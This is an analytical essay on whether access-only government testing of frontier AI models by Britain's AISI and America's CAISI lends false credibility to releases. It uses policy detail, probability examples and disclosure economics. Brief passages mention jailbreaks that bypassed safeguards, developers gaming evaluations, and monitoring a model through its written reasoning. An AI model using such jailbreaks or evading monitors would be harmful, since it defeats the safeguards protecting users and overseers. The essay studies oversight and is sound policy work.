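# Does government testing without a veto lend false credibility to AI releases?

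## What government testing of AI models is, and what it cannot do

In government testing of AI models, a public body examines an advanced AI system, usually before its public release, to learn whether it could help someone do serious harm. These systems are called frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The two best-known testing bodies are Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Neither has a veto, meaning the legal power to forbid or delay a release because of a test result.

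In access-only testing, the government can examine a model but cannot block its release. Once an institute has tested a model, the developer can say so at launch, and so can officials and journalists. Any such statement amounts to a government-tested label, even without an official mark or certificate. Critics argue that the label works as a public endorsement of releases the testers could not have blocked, and that it weakens the later case for licensing, which would require developers to get an authority's permission before releasing a model. Defenders answer that testers can qualify their findings, publish bad ones, or refuse to let anyone cite them in promotion. Much depends on what the institutes do in practice and what legal backing they have.

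### The two institutes

The British government founded AISI as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and gave it its current name in 2025. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-deployment tests and report that ten other countries have set up similar bodies. The government announced a further £120 million for AISI in October 2026 (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

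The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, and has changed its name twice. It began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden, after a 2023 executive order, according to Axios in *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in line with a presidential order of 29 September directing agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

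CAISI is small compared with its British counterpart, AISI. An Associated Press report, which ABC News ran as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer, in *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, put the year's total at about $15 million, including a loan, and reported that AISI had almost six times that amount and more than three times the staff. In November 2026 CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

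Both institutes look mainly at misuse. Cyber tests check whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Biological and chemical tests check whether it could give useful help to someone who wants to make a weapon. AISI also studies autonomy, meaning how far a model can pursue a task without human direction and whether people could still control it. 10 Downing Street announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that AISI had briefed the Prime Minister at the end of November 2026 on the prospect of AI systems that build their successors with little or no human involvement. NIST's page on the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* does not list autonomy. It commits the centre to "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", where only the words "such as" leave room for other risks.

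A test result may describe a different version of the model from the one the public later uses. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give CAISI models with safeguards reduced or removed so that evaluators can measure what the models can do without those limits. This is a sensible way to look for danger, but it does not by itself show how well the public version's safeguards work. Also, not every test is tied to a launch. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

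In Britain, AISI can report whether a model managed a given task, but it has no official standard of acceptable risk against which to call the model safe. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), put missing definitions of acceptable harm and missing risk thresholds first among ten gaps in the country's arrangements. Companies told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary, *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

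### American law

CAISI has access to American models because their developers agreed to provide it. Its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST said CAISI had renegotiated the older ones to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. The agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and other research. A spokesperson told Axios that the OpenAI and Anthropic partnerships now rest on updated memoranda of understanding. Such memoranda ordinarily record intentions without creating enforceable duties.

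President Trump added a further voluntary scheme on 2 June 2026, when he signed Executive Order 14409, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order directed several agencies to build the scheme within 60 days. It works as follows:

1. The agencies develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and set a threshold.
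2. A developer may ask the government whether a model under development crosses it. The director of the National Security Agency decides, and a model that does so becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government may together choose the partners who get the model early, with the security of critical infrastructure in mind.

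The 30 days are a maximum, so a much shorter review would also satisfy the order. The period ends when the trusted partners receive the model, which may be well before the public does. But *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, and *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, by CBS News, both described it as a period before public release. The order does not name CAISI. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work and consult the Commerce Secretary through the director of NIST.

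Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for the development or release of new models. In early May, Axios had mentioned reports that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models.

Crowell & Moring read the order as requiring no licences or safety tests and giving the government no power to stop a launch. The firm still called it the most far-reaching federal venture into the AI market so far. It compared the order with President Biden's of October 2023, which required developers of certain very large models to notify the government before training and to share the results of their own safety tests, but did not encourage them to hand over the models. President Trump rescinded Biden's order when he took office. Since then, American policy has moved towards giving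 the government more access to models with less compulsion.

The agencies finished the framework by its deadline at the start of August. Its tests are voluntary cybersecurity assessments, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them, or when companies would begin to use them, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. It had still not released the text on 10 September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. If a developer had announced then that its model had gone through the federal framework, no outsider could have checked what that involved.

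The changes since then concern private audit more than government testing. On 29 September six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and third-party evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On 3 December the companies agreed with officials to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and to aim for a review by an independent board committee by 31 January 2027, as CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). None of this gives CAISSI new powers. A strong federal statute is still only a prospect, and the president could veto it, as Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*.

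### British law

Britain's position is simpler because there is no statute to interpret. AISI cannot compel a company to share a model, so it relies on developers' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire the institute, think this way of working has come under threat. The Commons committee likewise said in November 2026 that AISI "is not a regulator", and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or action when the public assessment of a model's safety differs from the company's.

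The committee asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and for a new regulator separate from AISI. The regulator could require independent verification of safety claims, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control. AISI would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide how much risk the country should accept, and the regulator would enforce their decision. The government had not taken up those powers by the end of November, when the Prime Minister asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The committee also noted a difficulty that even a statute would face, which is that most of the developers concerned have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction.

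### Four possible arrangements

People debating government testing often conflate arrangements that differ considerably in law. The table separates them and gives their status in the United States and Britain in December 2026.

| Arrangement | What the government may do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary access | Test the models that developers choose to share | Exists in both countries |
| Compelled access without a veto | Demand a model for testing, but not hold up its release | Proposed: the Commons committee wants statutory access, though together with stronger powers |
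| Access with power to delay | Hold back a release because of what a test found | Proposed in Britain, for a regulator separate from AISI |
| Licensing | Keep every covered model off the market until an authority permits it | Exists in neither country; Executive Order 14409 disclaims it |

California's latest proposals do not fit neatly into any row of the table. According to Random Lengths News, in *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), Governor Newsom released recommendations in November 2026 that would require companies to undergo independent safety testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency, but companies would not need a permit for each release. The European Union's AI Act also falls outside the table. It lets the European Commission seek access to general-purpose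 models for evaluation, ask for their restriction or withdrawal, and fine companies that refuse.

### Powers elsewhere in the state

The US government may be able to stop the release of an AI model even though its testers have no veto. Section 5(a) of Executive Order 14409 preserves the authority that federal agencies already have by law, and some of that authority is considerable. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI is part of that department, but Transformer found that it was only peripherally involved and that its evaluations seemed to have little influence on the outcome. The same article noted that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal obligation to listen to CAISI.

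Critics can therefore fairly say that no rule ties test results to decisions about release, but they overstate their case if they say that no part of the American government could have blocked a tested model. Defenders cannot treat export controls as a substitute for a veto, because officials outside the testing body apply them, under laws written for another purpose, and may act without regard to what the testers found. If those officials do not block a release, that is only weak evidence that the model did well in its tests.

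### What the charge claims

The complaint about false credibility contains three claims, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

One claim is that people, whether members of the public, business customers, judges or legislators, treat government testing as an endorsement and so find a tested model more acceptable. Experiments, surveys and the history of comparable labels can provide evidence about this. A developer's eagerness to mention the test cannot settle the question, because the test may not change the audience's opinion. Defenders reply that testers can prevent the misreading by stating the limits of their findings and refusing to let developers use their name as a recommendation.

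Critics also say that people are wrong to trust a model more because a government has tested it. Whether the critics are right depends on what the tests accomplish. If testers find serious faults and developers fix them before launch, the model may deserve more trust than an untested one. The added trust is unearned if developers ignore the findings or the tests miss the dangers that matter. The relevant evidence is the record of actual tests and what followed them. Defenders reply that a test can make a model safer without a veto, because developers have their own reasons to fix the faults it uncovers.

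The remaining claim is that access-only testing makes licensing politically harder to win, because people who believe the government already checks AI models see less need for a stronger rule. This could be true even if the public has never heard of AISI or CAISI, as long as legislators have. It could also be true of testing that deserves its good reputation, since opponents of a compulsory scheme can point to a voluntary one that works well. Relevant evidence comes from experiments on support for weak and strong policies, and from how politicians and companies have argued about AI law. Defenders reply that testing helps prepare for licensing, because a licensing authority could not work without the staff, methods and evidence that the institutes are now building.

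## What a test label should tell the public in theory

The extra trust a government-tested AI model deserves depends on what happens after the test, and basic probability theory can quantify the difference.

### A worked example

Suppose that developers want to release 1,000 models, of which 200 are unsafe. A government institute tests all of them, and its test flags 80% of the unsafe models and 10% of the safe ones. These figures are invented for illustration. Nobody knows the real ones, and measuring them would first require an official definition of "unsafe", which Britain, for one, still lacks.

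The test flags 160 unsafe models and 80 safe ones, 240 altogether. Another 760 models go unflagged, and 40 of those are unsafe. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same result in percentages:

P(unsafe, given no flag) = (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.04 / 0.76 ≈ 5.3%

P(unsafe, given a flag) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.16 / 0.24 ≈ 67%

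The numerator of the first fraction is the share of models that are unsafe (0.2) multiplied by the share of unsafe models that the test misses (0.2). The denominator is that product plus the share of models that are safe (0.8) multiplied by the share of safe models that the test does not flag (0.9). The risk to the public then depends on what happens after the test.

| What follows the test | Models released | Unsafe models among them | Chance that a released model is unsafe |
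|---|---|---|---|
| A veto stops every flagged model | 1,000 − 240 = 760 | 200 − 160 = 40 | 40 / 760 ≈ 5.3% |
| Developers ignore the results | 1,000 | 200 | 200 / 1,000 = 20% |
| Developers hold back half of the flagged models, safe and unsafe alike | 1,000 − 120 = 880 | 200 − 80 = 120 | 120 / 880 ≈ 13.6% |
| The institute publishes each result and developers release everything | 760 unflagged, 240 flagged | 40 unflagged, 160 flagged | 5.3% if unflagged, 67% if flagged |

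The test is equally good in every row. But where developers ignore the results and nobody publishes them, the words "tested by the government" carry no information, because a tested model is as likely to be unsafe as one picked at random before the tests began.

The harm comes from the gap between the true risk and the risk a reader assumes. If developers ignore the test results, the risk is 20%, but a customer who assumes the government has a veto puts it at 5.3%, underestimating it almost fourfold. If developers hold back half of the flagged models, the same customer underestimates the risk by about eight percentage points. A customer who knows there is no veto and assumes testing changes nothing is right if developers ignore the results, but overestimates the risk if they hold some models back.

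The example also assumes that every model goes through the test. Under a voluntary scheme, careful developers may be more willing to hand their models over than careless ones. The label would then give the public some information about which developers are careful, even if nobody acted on the results. That information disappears once every leading company routinely takes part.

### Why a veto can earn confidence

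In the example, a veto improves the figures by removing bad models. Political scientists have argued that a veto also makes firms gather evidence they otherwise never would have. Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff built a mathematical model of this effect in *Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (2009), and a journal published a later version as *Approval regulation and endogenous consumer confidence* (2010). They use "approval regulation" to mean a regime like that of the US Food and Drug Administration, where a firm must experiment on its product and the regulator may refuse to let the product enter the market.

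In the model, neither the firm nor the regulator knows how good the product really is. The firm's estimate works like a record of past trials, where θ successes in n trials give an expected quality of θ/n. The regulator knows n, but knows only that θ is one of two neighbouring values. Before submitting the product, the firm may pay for up to two experiments, and the regulator sees the results. Each experiment adds one trial and, if it goes well, one success. The regulator is stricter than the firm by k, and approves only products whose expected quality is at least k.

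A firm with 3 successes in 10 trials has an expected quality of 0.30, so it has no chance of approval if k is 0.32. One successful experiment would raise the estimate to 4/11, or about 0.36, which is enough if the regulator recognises where the firm started. A firm with 2 successes in 10 trials would need two successful experiments, which would raise its estimate to 4/12, or about 0.33. Without a regulator who can veto a release, neither firm has any reason to pay for an experiment, since any release brings a positive return in this simple setting.

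Consumers then try products one at a time and switch when they expect to do better elsewhere. Because approved products have more evidence behind them, consumers are less uncertain about them and move more readily to the good ones. Carpenter and colleagues derive this result for consumers who are not averse to risk, and it holds even if regulation "produces little or no improvement in safety or quality". The evidence produced because approval required it can therefore justify confidence in an approved product, apart from any benefit of keeping bad products out.

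The argument depends on the powers to compel experiments and to refuse entry, and AISI and CAISI have neither. Access-only testing partly makes up for this, because the institutes run tests at public expense whether or not the developer would have paid for them. But it gives a developer with a disappointing result no reason to prove that the model is better than it looked. Carpenter and colleagues also assume that experiments are unbiased and their outcomes unpredictable, which is a lot to assume about AI tests that developers may be able to prepare for.

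The paper acknowledges that even a veto may not give users confidence. They gain none if they believe the firm has fooled the regulator, the two are colluding, or the regulator is negligent, or if the results never reach them. The model also leaves out sudden disasters, the "exploding toaster" of American debates on consumer finance, yet the AI institutes mostly test for disasters.

A veto is worth much less when the test behind it is poor. If the institute in the worked example had a veto but caught only 40% of unsafe models instead of 80%, it would let through 120 unsafe models and 720 safe ones, so about 14.3% of released models would be unsafe. That is slightly worse than the 13.6% that results when the institute uses the better test without a veto and developers hold back half of the models it flags.

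### How to read silence about results

Readers often learn that a test took place but not how it went. Economists have an old argument about what to infer from this silence, which Grossman (1981) illustrates in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* with a seller of apples in closed boxes. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may keep quiet but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples could have said "at least three" and charged more. If the seller promises at least six, buyers should conclude that there are exactly six. Since buyers will assume the lowest number consistent with the seller's statement, the seller does best to reveal the true number.

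Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who holds several pieces of evidence and chooses which to show. The buyer treats anything missing as unfavourable, so the salesman shows everything that matters to the purchase. In the process economists call unravelling, the best sellers disclose first to stand apart from the rest, then the next best disclose for the same reason, and so on until only the worst stay silent.

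By this argument, a developer in the worked example whose model the institute did not flag would publish that fact, since a 5.3% risk looks better than 20%. Only developers with flagged models would then keep quiet, so a model described as "tested", with no result attached, would have a 67% chance of being unsafe. Readers of the same announcement could therefore put the risk at 5.3% if they wrongly assumed that flagged models were vetoed, 20% if they expected nothing to follow from the test, or 67% if they reasoned like Grossman's buyers. Critics of access-only testing fear that readers will settle on 5.3%, whereas disclosure theory implies that they should infer 67%.

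It recommends it only under conditions that often fail. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, list eight assumptions behind the result and review what happens without them. Several matter for AI:

- **Disclosure costs nothing.** When it is costly, only sellers above a certain quality bother. A developer may also have a respectable reason for silence, because a detailed account of what a model can do in a cyberattack might help an attacker, and the American framework of 2026 measures cyber capabilities by a classified process.
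- **Quality runs along a single scale.** A model may do well on biological risks and badly on cyber risks, so that no single result ranks it against its rivals.
- **Sellers know their own quality.** A developer that has not received the institute's findings cannot publish them.
- **Buyers form sensible expectations about products whose sellers say nothing.** Whether people really do so is a question for laboratory experiments. Dranove and Jin note that patients may go on believing that their hospital is above average when it has disclosed no rating.
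- **Buyers will pay for any improvement in quality.** This is doubtful for much of what the institutes test. A company that buys a model to write its software gains little if the model refuses to help strangers make weapons, so even a perfectly informed buyer may not punish a developer for a bad result.

Silence is weaker evidence that a model is unsafe when some developers have innocent reasons for it. Suppose that half of the developers with unflagged models keep quiet for security reasons. Their 380 models, 20 of them unsafe, join the 240 flagged models whose developers are hiding the result. Of the 620 models with no published result, 180 are unsafe, or about 29%. Silence still suggests that a model is unsafe, but much less strongly than before. If every developer stays silent, the figure returns to 20%.

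Partial disclosure is harder to interpret than silence. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman picks the most favourable, and the buyer assumes that each unmentioned fact is no better than the worst of those mentioned. A developer with dozens of findings is in much the same position, because few people will read its launch post to the end. A trusting reader, unlike Milgrom's buyer, treats the selected results as typical, and is more likely to do so when a government institute's name appears beside them.

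Testers have interests too. Dranove and Jin describe bond-rating agencies that earn fees from the issuers they rate, and vehicle inspectors who may pass failing cars because a reputation for leniency brings in business. Government institutes take no such fees, but they depend on developers for access to the next model, and a developer might be less forthcoming after an institute publishes a damaging result. This gives institutes a possible motive to soften findings, but it isn't evidence that any has done so. According to one theoretical paper in Dranove and Jin's review, certifiers are more likely to inflate ratings when more consumers take ratings at face value. If that also holds for AI, a credulous public would be misled by the label and partly responsible for making it less reliable.

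### Compliance as display

Sociologists have raised a similar worry. Lauren Edelman studied how American employers responded to civil rights laws that forbade discrimination without specifying what employers had to do. Many created equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which came to count as proof of compliance whether or not they reduced discrimination. She called such measures symbolic. Michael Power, a scholar of accounting, argued in *The Audit Society* that audits can become rituals that reassure the public while checking an organisation's paperwork and controls more than its actual work.

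Neither writer's argument depends on anyone lying. Even when the audited body does real work and the auditor follows a real procedure, outsiders may be more reassured than the procedure can justify. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) draws on Power and Brian Pentland, another student of auditing, for the view that trust in auditors is a social product, which auditors and the people around them build over time under economic and political pressure. On that view, a testing body's reputation can stop reflecting the quality of its tests.

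In AI, "audit-washing" is the term that Goodman and Tréhu use in the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) for inadequate audits that let a company claim credit without doing the work, by analogy with greenwashing. They argue that a poor audit gives false assurance and can create "a permission structure around poorly designed or implemented AI". To guard against this, they want clear answers about who conducts an audit, what it covers, why it was ordered and what standards it follows. Manheim, Martin and colleagues, in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (2025), agree that standards are the weak point. They consider external audits better than internal ones, which easily become "safety-washing", but only if credible standards exist.

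Goodman and Tréhu's main case is more complicated than the label "washing" implies. In 2018 Facebook, now Meta, commissioned a civil rights audit from Laura Murphy, a former official of the American Civil Liberties Union, and Megan Cacace, a lawyer. In their 89-page report of July 2020, they called some of the company's decisions significant setbacks for civil rights. Sheryl Sandberg, then chief operating officer, replied that the company would adopt more of their proposals, but not all. There was no mechanism to enforce changes, and Goodman and Tréhu concluded that damage to the company's reputation was not enough to force reform.

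This looks like a failure of control more than a case of false credibility. The auditors were independent and published a bad result, so a reader of the report would have trusted Facebook less. In the terms of the worked example, the company released a flagged model and the public could see the flag. The same paper gives a better example of false assurance. A settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required Google to obtain outside assessments of its privacy programme. One assessment suggested perfect compliance in a period when several courts ruled against the company, including in cases that suggested it had broken federal wiretapping law. According to Goodman and Tréhu, such assessments measure a firm against its own goals, whereas an audit applies standards set by others. A clean result could therefore be accurate by the measure the assessor used and still mislead almost everyone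 else.

### The charge against government AI testing

The best-known criticism of AISI's lack of power came from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the effects of data and AI on society. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) appeared on 17 May of that year, when AISI was six months old. It drew on conversations with dozens of people who work on AI evaluation or on safety in industries such as pharmaceuticals, and made three objections to the tests themselves:

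1. Developers can game the tests, for instance by training a model on the questions that testers will use or by choosing which evaluations to run.
2. Small changes to a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably and override its safety features. An institute is therefore open to a "bait-and-switch", in which it examines one version and the public gets another.
3. Safety depends on the setting. A test of a general-purpose model gives little information about the safety of an app built on it, or about how people will behave when they use it.

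The article also noted that AISI lacked legal powers and that three of the four main developers had reportedly failed to give it early access to their latest models. It compared this to a system in which drug companies set their own trial standards and regulators cannot refuse approval. It concluded that "a testing regime is only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute." The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted AISI and other regulators to have powers to compel access, block releases and remove unsafe products from the market.

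That conclusion goes too far as a statement about information. In the worked example, published results distinguish models with a 5.3% risk from models with a 67% risk, even without a veto. If the test leads developers to hold back half of the flagged models, they hold back 80 unsafe ones. The conclusion is stronger as a statement about bargaining power. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that approval powers allow regulators in other industries to set standards and make companies meet them, and Carpenter and colleagues found something similar through a more formal analysis. The institute's later report, *Under the radar?*, took a more measured view. According to UKAuthority, it judged evaluations useful but insufficient on their own, and the institute's associate director Andrew Strait called them "worth investing in" as part of a wider set of tools.

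The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* is about what testing fails to deliver. It warned that businesses were adopting AI "without meaningful assurance", but it did not argue that AISI's name was supplying false assurance. Goodman and Tréhu do argue that inadequate audits provide false assurance, but they are writing about audits of algorithms in general. The charge of false credibility therefore needs both the Institute's account of what the tests cannot establish and Goodman and Tréhu's account of how an inadequate check becomes an excuse.

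### Where the argument fails

Defenders could reply that readers already discount the label. If everyone knows that AISI and CAISI cannot stop a release, nobody assumes a veto and the gap closes. The institutes have done something to make their role clear. All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes* records that AISI does not aim to certify any system or designate it as "safe". But a disclaimer corrects only the people it reaches. Suppose that three-quarters of readers correctly put the risk at 20% and the rest imagine a veto. The average estimate is then too low by less than four percentage points, but a quarter of readers still underrate the risk almost fourfold. It matters a good deal whether those readers are casual users or people who buy software for hospitals.

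The more serious reply is that testing leads developers to change their models. The AI Security Institute says it tests leading systems before release and works with the companies to improve their safety and security. If developers successfully repaired all 160 flagged unsafe models, 1,000 models would be released and 40 of them, or 4%, would be unsafe. Under a veto without repairs, the share would be 5.3%, because the 80 safe models flagged by mistake would be held back too. A reader who assumed a veto would therefore trust the repaired and released models slightly too little.

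Developers would need to fix about 92% of the flagged unsafe models to bring the share of unsafe models down to 5.3%. If they fixed half, the share would be 12%. A developer might also block only the particular trick that the testers used and leave the underlying weakness in place, so the model would pass a second test and still be unsafe.

Publishing every result would let readers judge for themselves, but it has drawbacks. If only 2% of models were unsafe, the same test would flag 16 unsafe models and 98 safe ones, so six in seven flags would be false alarms. A bare list of flagged models would then do unfair damage, and testers would be right to qualify what they publish. Dranove and Jin also cite work showing that a duty to disclose can discourage firms from looking for problems, as when a drug company limits its studies of side effects because it would have to reveal the findings. A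 developer that shares its models voluntarily can avoid a bad published result even more simply, by no longer sharing them.

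## How developers and testing bodies describe the tests

Most people who hear that a government tested an AI model hear it from the developer, the testing body or a journalist. Their wording shows what a company offers as reassurance and which limits of the testing it leaves out, but not what readers come to believe.

### What two developers have written

Five documents from two American companies give some idea of the range. Four are system cards, in which developers report a model's tests and safeguards at release:

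- OpenAI's card for ChatGPT agent, a product of July 2025 that browses the web and operates a computer for its user
- OpenAI's card for GPT-5, a model of August 2025
- Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model that only a small number of partners could use, for cyber defence
- Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one later model, with Mythos 5 reserved for vetted partners and Fable 5 carrying extra safeguards for general use

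The fifth document is OpenAI's blog post *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The table compares how the companies describe outside testing. Two companies cannot represent the whole industry, and OpenAI published all three of its documents within three months of one another.

| Document | Government body named | What it tested | Result given | Limits stated | Offered as a reason for confidence |
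|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT agent card | CAISI and AISI | Safeguards against biological misuse | AISI's only | Early rounds used another model; AISI had inside information | Only as help in improving safeguards |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 card | CAISI and AISI | Cyber, biological and chemical capabilities; safeguards | AISI's only, and only on safeguards | AISI had inside information | No |
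| OpenAI, blog post | CAISI and AISI | Product security (CAISI); biological safeguards (AISI) | Both | CAISI's work was "preliminary"; AISI had inside information | Yes |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview card | "Government organizations" | Several severe risks, alongside other outside groups | No | No | As part of the company's risk assessment |
| Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card | AISI, in a later section | Whether overseers can monitor the model through its written reasoning | Yes, in that section | Anthropic ran most evaluations itself | Outside testers contribute to launch decisions |

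OpenAI names both institutes and reports an AISI finding in all three of its documents. It reports a CAISI finding only in the blog post, although CAISI had evaluated GPT-5 in the same fields as AISI. The blog post is also the only one of the five documents that presents the tests outright as a reason for confidence.

That post appeared on 12 September 2025, after both products had launched. OpenAI wrote there that partnerships of this kind "strengthen confidence in the security of our systems" and that outside analysis "builds accountability and trust". It also listed "increasing adoption of AI" as a result, but gave no figures. This is good evidence that a developer sees commercial value in government testing. OpenAI openly called the work voluntary several times, but it never mentioned that neither institute could have stopped the launches. A reader could take "voluntary" to mean only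 that the company was happy to take part.

In the same post, OpenAI reported AISI's judgement that the safeguards had become substantially stronger during the collaboration. This judgement compares the safeguards with their earlier state and doesn't establish whether they were strong enough by the end.

The system cards are more restrained. In the GPT-5 card, OpenAI reports that AISI found several jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model to ignore its safety rules), and that one of them evaded every layer of protection and "is being patched". OpenAI was therefore telling customers at release that the model had an unfixed vulnerability. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI reports that it had patched all seven attacks it describes and would share the updated system for further testing. Until that testing took place, the public had only OpenAI's word that the patches worked.

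OpenAI does not attribute an overall verdict on the product to a government body in either card. The reassuring verdicts come from private testers. FAR.AI, a research organisation, concluded that ChatGPT agent seemed to resist biological jailbreaks better than comparable models it had tested. Pattern Labs, a security company, concluded that GPT-5 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. METR, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic risks from AI, thought GPT-5 unlikely to speed up AI researchers more than tenfold. Anthropic likewise cites METR's conclusions on Mythos 5 as consistent with its own judgement that the model had not crossed one of its risk thresholds. The charge of false credibility fits OpenAI's cards less well than its blog post, because the cards mainly report faults that government testers found. For the later GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave CAISI and AISI their own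 headings among the outside evaluations of cyber capabilities, alongside Irregular, a private firm.

Most of the caveats OpenAI attaches to AISI's findings make a bad result look less bad. OpenAI explains that AISI could read the reasoning of the models that monitor ChatGPT agent, which made its task easier than a real attacker's. OpenAI adds in the GPT-5 system card that anyone developing the unpatched attack would have set off numerous warnings and eventually lost access. According to the blog post, the company also switched off its system for banning accounts while AISI worked. These caveats are relevant because a flaw that takes inside help to find is less dangerous than one anybody could find.

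Readers also need to be warned that a test may find nothing because it did not cover the right things. OpenAI gives this warning elsewhere in the GPT-5 card, where it accepts that unknown jailbreaks might surface after release. It tolerates that risk mainly because such jailbreaks are hard to discover, people who try may be banned, and it expects to find and fix any that become public. It does not list the government tests among its reasons. METR cautions more generally in the card that if it had found serious risks of the kind it was looking for, the best time to act would already have passed, because those risks can arise from use inside the company or from theft of the model. A government test of autonomy that began shortly before launch would have the same problem.

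The term "early access" can also mislead readers into assuming that CAISI finished its work before the release. CAISI received early access to ChatGPT agent and used it to learn how the system was built, but according to OpenAI, CAISI later searched for security holes in the released product. Anything it found then came too late to affect the launch.

Anthropic writes less about its government testers but links outside testing more closely to its own decisions. It gave Mythos Preview to outside groups, "including government organizations", to test for risks such as cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation and loss of control, and it used the results in its overall risk assessment. In describing this testing, Anthropic does not say whether the results were good or bad, or whether they changed anyone's mind. It explains its decision to hold the model back from general release by citing the hacking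 ability it found in its own testing.

For Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic writes that outside evaluators contribute to its "launch decision-making processes". Anthropic promises only to consider their views, though a hasty reader might conclude that the launch required their agreement.

### What AISI claims for its tests

AISI has been much blunter than either developer about what its tests do not establish. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published three months after its launch, UK AISI described its tests as preliminary and "not comprehensive assessments of an AI system's safety". It said it would not designate any system "safe", offered no warranty that its feedback was accurate, and stated that it was "ultimately not responsible for release decisions". Ilott and Leung, writing as AISI's director and chief technology officer, went further in *Our First Year*.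 They denied that the tests were "government safety certificates" and added, "We never endorse the safety of a particular AI model."

UK AISI describes its role as limited, but it also claims some of the credibility that worries its critics. In the 2024 document, it called itself "a secondary check" and "a supplementary layer of oversight". In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it judged the science of evaluation "too nascent" for certification, but argued that independent tests support public confidence because they remove real or perceived conflicts of interest.

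These positions are compatible. A company's claim that its model resists jailbreaks deserves more trust once an independent team has tried to break it and reported the results, even if nobody certifies the model. But the added trust should depend on the report, because when the public can see neither the results nor the methods, it can rely only on the institute's reputation. Ilott and Leung acknowledged that AISI cannot publish all its results, since they often contain sensitive material, and AISI keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation.

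That name can cover very different amounts of work. In *Early lessons*, UK AISI set out three tiers of testing:

- **Light.** Automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. AISI itself warned that they have low accuracy.
- **Standard.** Staff work by hand to draw out the model's abilities and develop new attacks, sometimes with help from outside specialists. This takes one to two weeks.
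- **Elevated.** Experts probe the model in depth, and researchers may measure how much it helps people to complete harmful tasks. This can take several weeks.

AISI called the tiers a work in progress and an ideal end state. In principle, concerning or surprising results at one tier would trigger the next, so a model that looked unremarkable in the light tests might never go through the others. After any of the three tiers, a developer could truthfully announce that AISI had tested its model, and readers would not know from that which tests took place. AISI warned against drawing strong claims from automated tests alone, and admitted that it had a long way to go before it could claim to bring out everything a determined user might get from a model. If a model fails a dangerous task, that is much weaker evidence of safety in a light test than in an elevated one.

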